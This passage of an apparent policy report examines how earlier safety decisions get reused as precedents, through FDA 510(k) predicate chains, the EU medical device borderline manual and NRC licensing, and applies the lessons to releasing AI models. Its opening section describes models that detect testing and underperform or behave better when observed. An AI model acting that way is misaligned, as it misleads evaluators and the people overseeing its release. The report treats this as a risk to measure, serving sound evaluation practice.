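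An earlier decision may not settle a new use of a model, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer judged a model safe to release as a chatbot for registered customers, and an employee later wants to let it manage the company's servers. The earlier laboratory test has little bearing on what could go wrong there. The release decision is a precedent only for the use the developer considered, so the record should describe which users, tools and access the developer had in mind.

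Some models can detect that they are being tested, and they may then perform below their ability or behave better than usual. A score of 60% from such a model shows only that it can do at least that well. Training copies of A and the new model on demonstrations of the tasks may reveal hidden ability and make the comparison fairer. For tests of behaviour, the developer should record how often each model's written reasoning mentions being tested. If the new model's reasoning does so in 30% of runs and A's did in 5%, a fall in bad behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

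If the developer can't resolve such a doubt, it shouldn't rely on the earlier release. It can still rely on B's precedent, because a model that scores 85% while hiding some of its ability is, if anything, more dangerous than it looks.

For the model that scored 60% without tools, the entry on reuse might read:

> For biology only, we rely on version 1.0 of the decision to release Model A. The questions, elicitation effort, filters, users and permitted uses are the same, and the new model has no tools. It scored 60%, against 65% for A. In a question-by-question comparison, the 95% interval for the new model's score minus A's is entirely below zero. There was no mention of a test in either model's reasoning. We will reopen this decision if anyone gives the new model tools, or if better elicitation raises either score above 65%.

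## What happened when medical devices were cleared by comparison with earlier ones

Most medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the American market because they resemble earlier ones. Since 1976, a manufacturer has been able to sell a new device once the agency finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Under this procedure, called 510(k) after a section of the law, thousands of safety decisions have each relied on an earlier one.

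### How the FDA compares two devices

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, as Hines, Lurie and colleagues explain in *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010). Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, carry so little risk that manufacturers can sell them without a review. Most Class III devices, which are high-risk or novel, need premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, generally with clinical trials. Most Class II devices, including surgical meshes, go through 510(k).

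The manufacturer first chooses a predicate device. According to the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), this can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, one the agency has moved out of Class III, or one cleared through 510(k). A device can't be a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. But manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily, and a device recalled this way can still be a predicate.

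The FDA then works through up to four questions:

1. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device fails.
2. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, the FDA can find them equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the new device fails.
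4. If they don't, do sound test methods and data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

The application includes a summary for the public, which must compare the technology of the two devices. The summary names only the immediate predicate, so a reader who wants to know why the FDA cleared that predicate has to find the predicate's own summary.

In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA describes the 510(k) standard as comparative, whereas premarket approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. A new device can therefore be cleared if it is only as good as a mediocre earlier device. The agency defends this as a balance between safety and getting devices to patients quickly. In fiscal year 2006, the average 510(k) review took 54 days, compared with 283 for premarket approval. Only 10–15% of 510(k) applications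 contained any clinical data, according to Hines and colleagues.

Clearing a device by comparison with an earlier one makes sense when the change is small. If a manufacturer puts a new handle on a familiar scalpel, surgeons would learn almost nothing from a clinical trial, and the trial would delay the product.

The question about intended use leaves room for argument. ReGen, an American company, ran a two-year trial of an implant to replace damaged knee cartilage and found no benefit on any of the three main clinical outcomes. It then applied under 510(k), claiming that the implant was a surgical mesh like those used for hernias. Choosing mesh as the predicate let ReGen argue that laboratory measurements such as tensile strength should count for more than the trial. The FDA refused twice but cleared the implant on the third attempt, in December 2008. Nine months later the agency criticised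 its own review, which it had altered under pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

### From a drug test to a cancer test

Small differences can add up even when every comparison looks reasonable. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS, a kit that tested for illicit drugs. In 2005 it cleared the BioPlex 2200 software, which helps diagnose autoimmune disorders from blood tests, by comparison with that kit. In 2008 it cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test by comparison with the BioPlex software. The Pathwork test compares gene activity in a tumour with that in 15 common tumours to find out where a cancer began.

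All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, but a wrong answer from the tumour test could lead a doctor to treat the wrong cancer. Hines and colleagues use this chain to illustrate "predicate creep", the gradual drift of new devices away from the original predicate. The formal chain of equivalence led back to a drug test, but that test's safety record could not have justified the tumour test. Hines and colleagues picked their cases as illustrations, and the chain doesn't show that the tumour test worked badly.

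A manufacturer can also combine features from several predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features, each found in a different earlier device. It therefore reached the market without clinical testing of the combination. The manufacturer later had to recall it because it shed particles.

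Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices under 15 product codes, the labels that the FDA uses to group devices with similar uses and technology. One code was for surgical gauze and another for operating tables. They suggest using a change of product code along a chain as a quick sign of possible drift, because comparing every device's technology by hand is slow and the details are often unavailable. They tried this on only one robot. A new code doesn't mean that a device is unsafe, but it can help a reviewer decide which devices to examine.

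### The family tree of surgical meshes

In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as public records allowed. The typical mesh had one immediate predicate but 33 ancestors over about seven generations.

A long chain of comparisons gives reviewers many chances to miss an important difference. If the chance of missing one is 5% in each of seven independent comparisons, the chance of missing at least one is about 30%.

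Zargar and Carr traced 52 of the 74 meshes with a named predicate to products on sale before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that devices were safe and effective. They could not trace the others that far because records were missing. The chains of comparison for 183 later products led back to one old product, Mersilene Mesh.

The records were worst for the meshes with the most descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 each. Two of these dated from before 1976 and had no safety evidence on the FDA's website. Six had no public summary, although the law requires the evidence of equivalence to be public. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving proper details or results, and none contained clinical data. Hundreds of later decisions therefore depended on evidence that outsiders could not examine.

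Twelve of the 74 meshes descended from at least one of three products that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Those products had been on sale for three to five years before the recalls, long enough to become predicates. A mesh descended from a recalled product didn't necessarily have the same flaw, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of a design carries over from one device to the next. But someone should have checked whether it did, and the public summaries made that difficult.

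Exceptions can also last much longer than intended. In 1976 Congress let high-risk devices that were already on sale stay there until the FDA called for full applications. Hines and colleagues followed 135 types of these devices and found that the agency still hadn't finished with 22 of them in 2009, thirteen years after a deadline Congress had set. Until the FDA finished with a type, manufacturers could keep using devices of that type as predicates.

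### Whether recalled predicates lead to more recalls

In January 2023 the medical journal JAMA published two much larger studies, both based on recalls. Recalls have their own classes, and Class I is the most serious, for faults with a high probability of harming or killing patients.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined the 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall. Manufacturers had also used 104 of the 156 as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

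*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of these devices (11.4%) had had at least one Class I recall or less serious Class II recall. About 94% of the devices had no predicate with an ongoing recall. For the 0.8% that cited three or more such predicates, the chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (interval 2.8 to 15.8), or roughly one in five instead of one in nine.

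The second effect is much smaller, at least partly because the two studies measure different things. One covers only the most serious recalls, while the other includes many milder ones and measures whether the predicates' recalls were still open. Everhart and colleagues also found slightly more recalls among devices with more predicates and slightly fewer among those with older predicates.

Eric Henry, who advises companies on regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, was not alarmed. He pointed out in an interview with Schmitt (2023) in *Expert* that a manufacturer may recall a sound product because of a later change to it or unforeseen circumstances. Companies also correct faults all the time, and a correction counts as a recall even if the product stays on sale. Such recalls show little about whether the original clearance was right.

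This is a good reason not to treat every recalled predicate as a bad one. It is a weaker explanation for a 6.4-fold difference, because unrelated accidents would have to happen much more often in some families of devices than in others. That is possible, since a careless manufacturer may have faults in both an old device and its successor, and some products are dangerous whenever they fail. Pai (2021) found in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that insulin pumps had the most complaints of any product type examined and eight Class I recalls. Yet the public descriptions of the recalled pumps had little in common with those of pumps still on sale, so copying may not be the main cause.

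Both JAMA studies are observational, and researchers can match or adjust only for differences they can measure, so the studies can't show that a device would have been safer with another predicate or that a clinical trial would have found the fault. Recall rates are also a poor way to compare routes to market, because the devices that need premarket approval and its clinical trials are riskier to begin with. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 devices and found that 97% of those with recalls had come through 510(k), but that the rate of serious recalls was 7.3 times as high for devices with premarket approval.

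A reviewer can still use a recalled predicate as a warning sign without knowing whether it caused the later fault. Henry similarly advised manufacturers to keep watching their predicates, and the predicates of those predicates, after their own products go on sale.

### The ancestors of medical AI

Many AI devices were also cleared by comparison with quite different devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) examines the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had a direct predicate without AI. The AI's task also often changed between a device and its predicate, especially in radiology. A program that outlines an organ on a scan can fail in quite different ways from one that searches the organ for tumours. The researchers found only a few recalls that might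 have involved the AI itself, so they were mostly concerned about what could go wrong.

The pattern continued in 2024, when 159 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised went through 510(k), according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than a third of these devices' main predicates did not use AI. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, which leaves little time for rare faults to appear.

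*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers issued 43% of the 182 recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

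The comparison of timing needs some caution because many AI devices haven't been on sale long enough to have late recalls, so early ones will make up a larger share. Lee and colleagues also relied on public reports of validation, and a manufacturer may have tested a device without publishing the results.

A newer study makes the link with missing evidence look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which had recalls. The raw figures resemble the earlier result:

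| Clinical performance study | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Of the devices that combined software with hardware, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of those that were only software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, devices with no information about a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with such information (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a large one. Their method also deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero. Only 43 devices were recalled, which is too few to tell how much clinical evidence reduces recalls of medical AI.

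### What the FDA has tried to change

In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push manufacturers towards newer ones. It dropped the focus on age after public comments. An old implant may have decades of evidence behind it, while newer software may have better protection against hackers. Everhart and colleagues found a small advantage for older predicates, which suggests that dropping the focus on age was sensible.

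Instead, the agency issued draft guidance in September 2023. A manufacturer with several valid predicates should prefer one that:

- went through clearance with well-established test methods;
- meets or exceeds expectations for safety and performance;
- has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use;
- has had no recall related to its design.

The last point partly answers Henry's objection, because it leaves out recalls with other causes. But the guidance would not bind anyone, and a major change to 510(k) would have to come from Congress. In March 2026 the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, "not for implementation". The agency's agenda, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, listed it only as under construction, along with guidance on clinical data and on implants. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports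 that the top priorities for the following year include AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

A manufacturer without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which Congress created in 1997 for novel, lower-risk devices. At first the FDA had to reject a device under 510(k) before the manufacturer could apply, but since 2012 manufacturers have been able to apply directly. The FDA assesses the device without comparing it to a predicate. If it grants the request, it defines a new device type and usually sets "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of that type. The new device can then serve as a predicate.

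On 30 November 2026, the FDA published an order classifying software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the order's special controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. The agency classified the software in December 2023 but took almost three years to write the classification into federal regulations.

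De Novo review is slower than 510(k) review, with a median of 372 days compared with 151 for AI devices authorised in 2024. Only nine of those devices used De Novo. In October 2026 FDA officials discussed proposed changes to the route as part of the next agreement on industry fees, according to RAPS's *Experts offer insights on de novo requests, MDUFA VI changes*.

A fresh review can still rest on weak evidence. Hines and colleagues describe a magnetic stimulator for depression whose manufacturer first claimed it was equivalent to electroconvulsive therapy. In its trial, treated patients improved only 1.7 points more on a 60-point scale than patients given a sham treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA rejected the comparison but later allowed the device onto the market through the De Novo pathway, for a narrower use that the company had identified after seeing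 the results. A flaw in the first device of a new type can also affect a whole product line. Pai found that every current device for administering nitric oxide descended from one De Novo device that had been recalled for design flaws.

### Checks before reusing a decision

An AI developer that reuses earlier decisions can avoid much of this trouble. Suppose it wants to release a fifth model with the same biology filters as the first four. The fifth model's record cites the fourth's, which cites the third's, and so on back to the record for the first model, the only one that testers assessed in full.

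The developer should write out the whole chain of comparisons and mark every change in users, tools, safeguards or permitted uses, much as Lefkovich and Rothenberg mark changes of product code. It should then compare the fifth model directly with the first. Someone needs to read the first model's test logs and the recorded reasons for the decision about it. If these are missing, the developer has no evidence to reuse and should assess the fifth model in full.

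Next, the developer should search for anything that has gone wrong with the four earlier models since their release, and record the cause. If an outsider got past the third model's filters, the fifth has the same weakness until someone fixes it. If the third model's problem came from a later software update that the fifth doesn't use, the earlier decision may still hold. The developer needs an internal equivalent of the FDA's recall database for this search, and should repeat the search after releasing the fifth model.

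Combining reassuring parts of different decisions is risky. One earlier model may have been acceptable with web access and another with long unsupervised work, but neither decision covers a model with both. The combination needs its own test, as the hip implant did. If the fifth model does badly in a direct test, its resemblance to the fourth doesn't justify ignoring the result.

A chain of comparisons should have a limit, even if each comparison is careful. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances for medical AI that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A developer could likewise require a full assessment after three reuses or 12 months, whichever comes first. Those numbers are a judgement, and the right ones depend on how fast the models change and how bad a mistake would be. A shorter limit requires more testing, but most of the work that reuse saves is repeat testing of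 models that have barely changed.

If no earlier model is similar enough, the developer can write conditions for later models into the first decision, as the FDA does for devices in its De Novo process. For its first model that manages company servers, the developer might require every successor to run under the same monitor and to be tested, with its own tools and access, to show that it doesn't accidentally delete files.

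## Building a book of decided cases: the European medical device manual

American manufacturers search the FDA's old clearances for a predicate that suits their product. European regulators have built something closer to a casebook. When they find a type of product difficult to judge, they try to agree on an answer and publish it for everyone to use.

In the EU, the authority in each country where a product is on sale, rather than a single agency, decides whether the product is a medical device or something else, such as a medicine, a cosmetic or ordinary equipment. It also decides which risk class a device belongs to, from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. The class determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. An independent certifier called a notified body must assess medium- and high-risk devices before the manufacturer can add the CE mark, which allows sale throughout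 the EU.

People can read the same rule differently. Companies that make a glue for permanently closing varicose veins disagreed about whether it mattered how long the body takes to break the glue down, so some put it in class IIb and others in class III. In the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Manual on borderline and classification for medical devices* (2026), the national authorities settled on class III because the rule covers implants that the body absorbs and gives no time limit.

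### The Helsinki procedure

The authorities reach these answers through the Helsinki procedure, named after the city where they agreed on it in 2002. They revised it when new EU laws on devices took effect, and the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Helsinki Procedure 2021* (2021) sets out the current steps. A working group of authorities from all the member states, chaired by the European Commission, runs the procedure. Trade associations and other stakeholders attend as observers.

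Most questions never get that far. An authority first looks for an answer in the law, in precedent and in published guidance. If it can't find one, or if a manufacturer or trade association has asked for an EU-wide opinion, it sends an enquiry to all the other authorities.

The enquiry form resembles a decision record. The authority describes the product, the manufacturer's stated purpose for it, and the problem. It gives its own opinion, its reasons and a proposed solution, along with any opinions from the manufacturer and the notified body. It also cites the relevant guidance and scientific literature. If it attaches the instructions for use, it removes the names of the manufacturer and the product.

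The other authorities have one month to reply, and each reply goes to all of them. They should answer even if they have no opinion. They must give reasons in complex cases, particularly when they disagree or propose a different solution.

The authority that started the enquiry then writes two summaries. The full one, for authorities only, gives each authority's position and reasons. The redacted one goes to the observers as well, so it leaves out which authority said what and anything that might identify the manufacturer or device. If more than 75% of the authorities that gave an opinion agree, the same authority also drafts an entry for the manual. From the first enquiry, the timetable is:

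| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Authorities reply to the enquiry | 1 month |
| The initiating authority writes the summaries and a draft entry | 1 month |
| Authorities and observers comment | 1 month |
| The initiating authority amends the draft | 2 weeks |
| It agrees the text with the Commission | 2 weeks |
| It sends out the draft for a vote | 1 week |
| Authorities vote | 2 weeks |
| The initiating authority announces the result | 1 week |
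| Authorities send final comments on wording | 2 weeks |

The planned total time is five months and two weeks, plus the wait for the next edition of the manual. The last round of comments can change the wording but not the decision.

An entry passes if at least 75% of the voting authorities are in favour. The group treats an abstention as agreement with the majority, and it treats an authority that doesn't reply as abstaining. The wording of the rule allows two ways of calculating the 75%. Suppose seven of 27 authorities vote for an entry, six vote against and 14 don't reply. The entry fails if only the votes cast are counted, since 54% of them are in favour, but it passes if the 14 count as agreeing with the seven, which brings the total to 21 of 27, or 78%.

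Counting silence as agreement stops inattentive authorities from blocking a decision. It also means an entry can rest on the considered views of only a few countries. Readers of the manual can't tell when this has happened, because the entries don't include the votes.

If the authorities don't agree at the start, the initiating authority circulates the summaries without a draft, and everyone has two months to send more evidence. The authorities then discuss the case at a meeting without the observers. A case that fails at the voting stage goes to the same kind of meeting. If the authorities reach a preliminary agreement there, they vote on a new draft.

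After two failed votes, or a meeting without agreement, the group must look for more information, set up a task force, or ask the EU's medicines, chemicals or food safety agency for an opinion. It then discusses the case once more. The procedure has no further step, so the hardest cases can end without an answer.

When an enquiry ends, the initiating authority sends the Commission a file of everything relevant, and the Commission archives it on a shared platform. If the initiating authority does nothing for three months and doesn't ask for more time, the group treats the case as stopped and archives it too. The manual doesn't list stopped cases. A manufacturer would benefit from knowing that the authorities had tried and failed to classify a product like its own, since it could then expect different answers in different countries.

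### The root canal solutions

Each entry in the manual has a background, which describes the product and the question, and an outcome. One of the best entries is about two liquids that dentists use to wash out the root canal of an infected tooth. One contains 3% sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach, and the other contains 2% chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.

The manufacturer sold both as medical devices. It argued that each acted as "a liquid mechanical file" that dissolved and washed away dead tissue, and that this mechanical action dealt with the infection. It did not claim that they disinfected the tooth.

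Under EU law, a product is not a medical device if its principal action is pharmacological, immunological or metabolic. The authorities accepted that the solutions could be devices, provided the manufacturer could show they worked mainly by rinsing. But both substances kill microbes, and either would count as a medicine if used separately. Under Rule 14 of the classification rules, a device that contains such a substance belongs in class III if the substance has a supporting action of its own. The authorities therefore put the solutions in class III, the highest class.

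They also wrote down what evidence would change the result. The manufacturer would have to prove with rigorous tests that the substance had no antibacterial or antiseptic action in or on the body. Leaving disinfection out of the product's claims was not enough, because only scientific evidence counts on this point.

That principle is also useful outside dentistry. A company that adds an antiseptic to a wound rinse can see that describing the rinse as a cleaner won't get it a lower class, and can see which fact it would need to disprove to get one.

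Another product in the manual helps to show the limits of the decision. Dentists use a gel with hydrogen peroxide to remove plaque, either alone or with a motorised brush. Like the root canal solutions, it kills bacteria and helps to clear material from teeth. But the authorities considered killing microbes to be the gel's principal action, so they decided that it wasn't a medical device. A manufacturer of a third dental product therefore has to find out whether the antimicrobial effect is the product's principal action or only supports it.

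The root canal entry leaves out which tests would be rigorous enough and how a manufacturer should show that rinsing is the principal action, so two authorities could apply the entry faithfully and still disagree about the same laboratory study.

### A thinner entry

The entry on a chemical treatment for textiles is much less helpful. The manufacturer intended it to prevent influenza, COVID-19 and hospital infections that people pick up from surfaces, especially fabric. The authorities decided that it wasn't a medical device because it "does not act on individual patients" but changes the properties of the textile. They cited no provision of the law and gave no example of a change that would have led to a different decision.

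Elsewhere in the manual, the authorities decided that covers for medical examination tables are devices. These covers prevent infections from passing between patients through a shared surface, and the authorities added that the material makes no difference. A third product filters the air around a patient during minor surgery to reduce the risk of infection. The authorities decided that it isn't a device because it controls the environment and doesn't act directly in or on the body.

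All three products keep microbes away from patients, and none treats the body. The authorities didn't write down why they separated them. The reason may be that a cover is a finished product for use with patients, while the textile treatment is an ingredient with many uses, but that wouldn't explain the result for the air filter. A company that sells table covers made of treated fabric could find one entry in its favour and two against it.

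Two entries on software raise a similar problem. The authorities decided that an app that estimates a user's risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection is not a device, because it relies mainly on the sexual behaviour of users and their contacts, not on physiological measurements. But a medical calculator that estimates a patient's stroke risk is a device, in class IIa or higher, because doctors use the score to choose treatment. An app that estimated the risk of heart disease from smoking and exercise, and sent the result to a doctor, would fall between these two cases.

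### How well the group has kept it up

Under the procedure, the Commission "shall update the manual at a fixed frequency of every 3 months". It has not kept to this.

| Version | Date | Months since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2022 | – |
| 2 | December 2022 | 3 |
| 3 | September 2023 | 9 |
| 4 | September 2025 | 24 |
| 5 | April 2026 | 7 |

Quarterly updates would have produced 14 new versions by April 2026 instead of four. The Commission can't publish cases that the authorities haven't finished, so some of the delay started earlier in the process. But a reader in the summer of 2025 couldn't tell whether the authorities still stood by the 2023 entries or had stopped looking at them. A dated note that there were no new cases would have helped a little.

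Version 5 has 29 entries, not counting cross-references, or about six for each year since the new law on devices took effect in May 2021. Only two concern software, and neither mentions machine learning. Only one concerns in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body. There are no entries for 12 of the 22 rules for classifying medical devices, or for any of the seven rules for diagnostics.

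A casebook only has to cover the hard cases, and most products are easy to classify. Comparing these numbers with the more than 7,000 generic groups of medical devices on the world market therefore exaggerates the shortfall. The number of enquiries that authorities started, finished and abandoned would show it better. The Commission keeps a list of open cases for the working group, but the manual doesn't include it.

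One strength of the manual is its many negative decisions. In 13 of the 29 entries, the authorities found that the product was not a medical device. Manufacturers can therefore compare products that qualified with products that did not, which they could not do with a list of American predicates.

The manual also has small mistakes. Its index leaves out the examination table covers and gives page 8 for the root canal solutions, which are on page 9. These are easy to fix, but someone who relies on the index could miss the one entry that helps their case.

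### The cases left behind by the new law

The manual had a much larger predecessor, in which authorities collected their decisions under the three EU directives that governed medical devices from the 1990s. The eighteenth version of that earlier manual covered 94 types of product, according to the law firm Allen & Overy. The last version was the European Commission's *Manual on borderline and classification in the Community regulatory framework* (May 2019).

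Two regulations then replaced the directives, one for medical devices from May 2021 and one for diagnostics from May 2022. The working group began a new series in September 2022 rather than carrying the old cases over, so the new device law had no manual for its first 15 months. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Background note on the use of the Manual on borderline and classification* explains that nobody will update the old manual, but it will stay available while devices certified under the directives remain on the market.

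The group had good reason not to copy the old answers, because some were no longer right. Mezher (2018) reports in *European Commission Updates Borderline Device Classification Manual* that the old manual placed a phone app for assessing moles in class I. Under Rule 11 of the new device regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher. A manufacturer that followed the old entry today would probably choose too low a class and might skip a legally required assessment by a notified body.

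Other old decisions may still be sound because the relevant definition hardly changed, but readers have to work out which ones for themselves. Van Raamsdonk (2026), writing for the consultancy Emergo by UL, called the new manual "quite succinct" compared with the old one, even after the additions of April 2026.

When the law changed, the group could have marked each old entry as still valid, overturned, or needing a new decision. One person spending an hour on each of the about 100 entries could have finished a first pass in less than three weeks. Getting 27 countries to agree on the results would have taken far longer, but even a provisional list of the entries that depended on reworded rules would have shown manufacturers which answers to distrust.

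A court ruling can outlast such a change more easily. In the entry on the plaque gel, the authorities relied on a 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about antimicrobial products. Its reasoning still applied because it interpreted the law on medicines, which the new device regulation did not replace. An old manual entry could have been equally useful if it had separated the reasoning that depended on the device directives from the rest.

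### Legal status

The manual's opening page describes the entries as agreements between national authorities and as one tool for deciding individual cases. The manual is not law, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of EU law. Although the Commission chairs the working group and reviews each draft, the manual does not represent the Commission's official position.

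A national authority must still examine each product on its own facts, under the supervision of the courts, and can reach a different result from the manual. A manufacturer that follows an entry therefore has a good argument, but no guarantee that the authority will accept it.

The regulations also contain formal EU procedures for disputes about whether a product is a device and which class it belongs to. Nobody had used them by the end of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). The authorities also had an informal route, which didn't bind them.

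### Whether decisions became more uniform

There is little evidence that the manual has made decisions more consistent. The Commission evaluated the Helsinki procedure and judged it ineffective and too lengthy. Cases took 347 days on average, about twice the planned time. The Commission blamed a shortage of staff, and also the lack of mandatory outcomes, which gave countries little reason to take part.

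Low participation makes the rule on abstentions more troubling. An authority that never replied counts as agreeing, but it hasn't thought about the case and may not feel obliged to follow the result.

At first glance, disputes seem to have fallen. Authorities in nine countries reported 26 decisions on classification disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies under the new regulations, 23 for devices and three for diagnostics. Under the old device directives, authorities in 11 countries had reported 167 such decisions between 2014 and 2021. One country reported that court cases had dropped from 77 to two.

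The Commission warned that these numbers don't prove greater legal certainty, since the cost of a dispute or the speed of a country's courts could also explain them. Another likely reason is that many older devices are still sold under their old certificates, so their manufacturers haven't yet had to argue about the new rules. In a public consultation, only about 40% of respondents agreed that the group's guidance in general brought legal clarity.

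None of this measures uniformity directly. One direct test, which the evaluation does not include, would be to give several authorities the same product descriptions, some covered by an entry and some not, and compare how often their answers matched. If the entries work, the authorities should agree more often on products close to a decided case.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to put a version of the procedure into law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also have the European Medicines Agency help national authorities coordinate on these cases. Osborne Clarke's *Planned EU medtech changes and codified Helsinki procedure support consistent qualification* (2026) describes the main changes:

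- A manufacturer, notified body, authority or the Commission could ask a panel of experts whether a product is a medical device. Member states could then ask the Commission for a binding decision.
- An authority dealing with a dispute over a product's class would consult the other countries on its draft decision within 30 days. If none objected with reasons, it would decide within 90 days of receiving the case.
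- If a country did object with reasons, a panel would give an opinion within 30 days, and the authority would then decide.
- Authorities would publish their decisions and the panels' opinions on classification, apart from confidential information.

In disputes over a product's class, silence would still count as consent, but one reasoned objection would be enough to bring in the experts. That seems better than a vote in which absent countries may make up most of the majority. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the published outcomes to grow into something like case law, and says manufacturers may then find it harder to argue that their product deserves different treatment.

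The proposal still has to pass. The European Parliament's health committee kept most of it but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* gives the expected adoption date as the second quarter of 2027.

### What makes an entry reusable

An entry is useful for a new product only if readers can tell which facts decided the old case. The entry on custom-made skull implants makes these facts clear. The authorities put the implants in class III because they touch the dura mater, the outer membrane around the brain, and added that an implant doesn't need to affect the tissue beneath it to fall in that class. The maker of a quite different implant meant to touch the same membrane can apply this reasoning without asking anyone.

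A good entry also explains why the losing argument was rejected. Some manufacturers put needles for washing out root canals in class I, arguing that the treatment is not surgical because the dentist doesn't cut the gum. The authorities replied that the dentist has to drill an opening into the tooth, and that this temporary opening is not a natural or permanent way into the body, so they chose class IIa. A manufacturer with the same argument about another dental tool can now see why it will fail.

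Readers need to know what would change the result, as with the root canal solutions, because this can prevent a second enquiry. In another entry, the authorities decided that a machine for preparing a medicinal foam was not a device, because it doesn't deliver the foam to the patient. They added that if the manufacturer included a CE-marked syringe for injecting the foam, the set would fall under the device regulation as a procedure pack.

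When two entries seem to conflict, each should cite the other and state the fact that distinguishes them. The manual's cross-references only point to the same case under another heading. If the entries on the textile treatment and the table covers had cited each other in this way, the authorities would have had to explain the difference or recognize that they couldn't explain it.

Each entry should also carry a date and the exact provision it applies. The entries in the manual have no dates. To find out that the September 2023 version added irrigation solutions, a reader has to compare old versions or come across a notice like the one from Romania's medicines regulator, ANMDMR (2023). If every entry named its provision, the working group could search for the cases affected by a change in the law instead of starting the manual again from scratch.

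Finally, readers should be able to see how contested a decision was. An entry that passed with one reasoned objection deserves more trust than one with six, or one on which half the authorities never replied. The group already writes a redacted summary of the replies for its observers. The Commission could publish that summary beside the entry once someone had checked it for remaining confidential details.

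## Decided cases in nuclear licensing, research ethics and data protection

European device authorities publish a case for general use once enough of them agree on it. American nuclear reviewers, by contrast, reuse the reasons their colleagues gave for individual plants. American research ethics boards mostly keep their reasons private. European data protection regulators have written fictitious cases to teach a rule.

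### How nuclear reviewers find a precedent

A nuclear power plant in the United States runs under a licence that fixes many details of its operation. If the operator wants to change one of them, such as how often it inspects a component, it may need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend the licence. NRC staff write a safety evaluation for each request, giving the technical, safety and legal basis for the decision.

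NRC staff follow the agency's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), known as LIC-101. It requires an evaluation to explain the staff's reasoning to someone unfamiliar with the request, partly because a court can overturn a decision that the agency can't justify. The operator must submit any information the evaluation relies on to the official record, under oath. Like the FDA's drug reviews, these evaluations settle one case at a time, but they contain much of what a later reviewer would need.

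The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRR's License Amendment/Safety Evaluation Process* (2001) gives the clearest account of the search. It describes Office Letter 803, which LIC-101 replaced in August 2001. The letter defined a precedent as an earlier decision with a similar proposed change and a similar regulatory basis. The project manager, who runs the review, had to keep looking until satisfied that there was a suitable precedent or that none existed. The letter suggested asking colleagues, operators and their contractors, some of whom had built their own systems for finding precedents. It also listed model evaluations, the agency's databases and notices of amendments in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as places to look.

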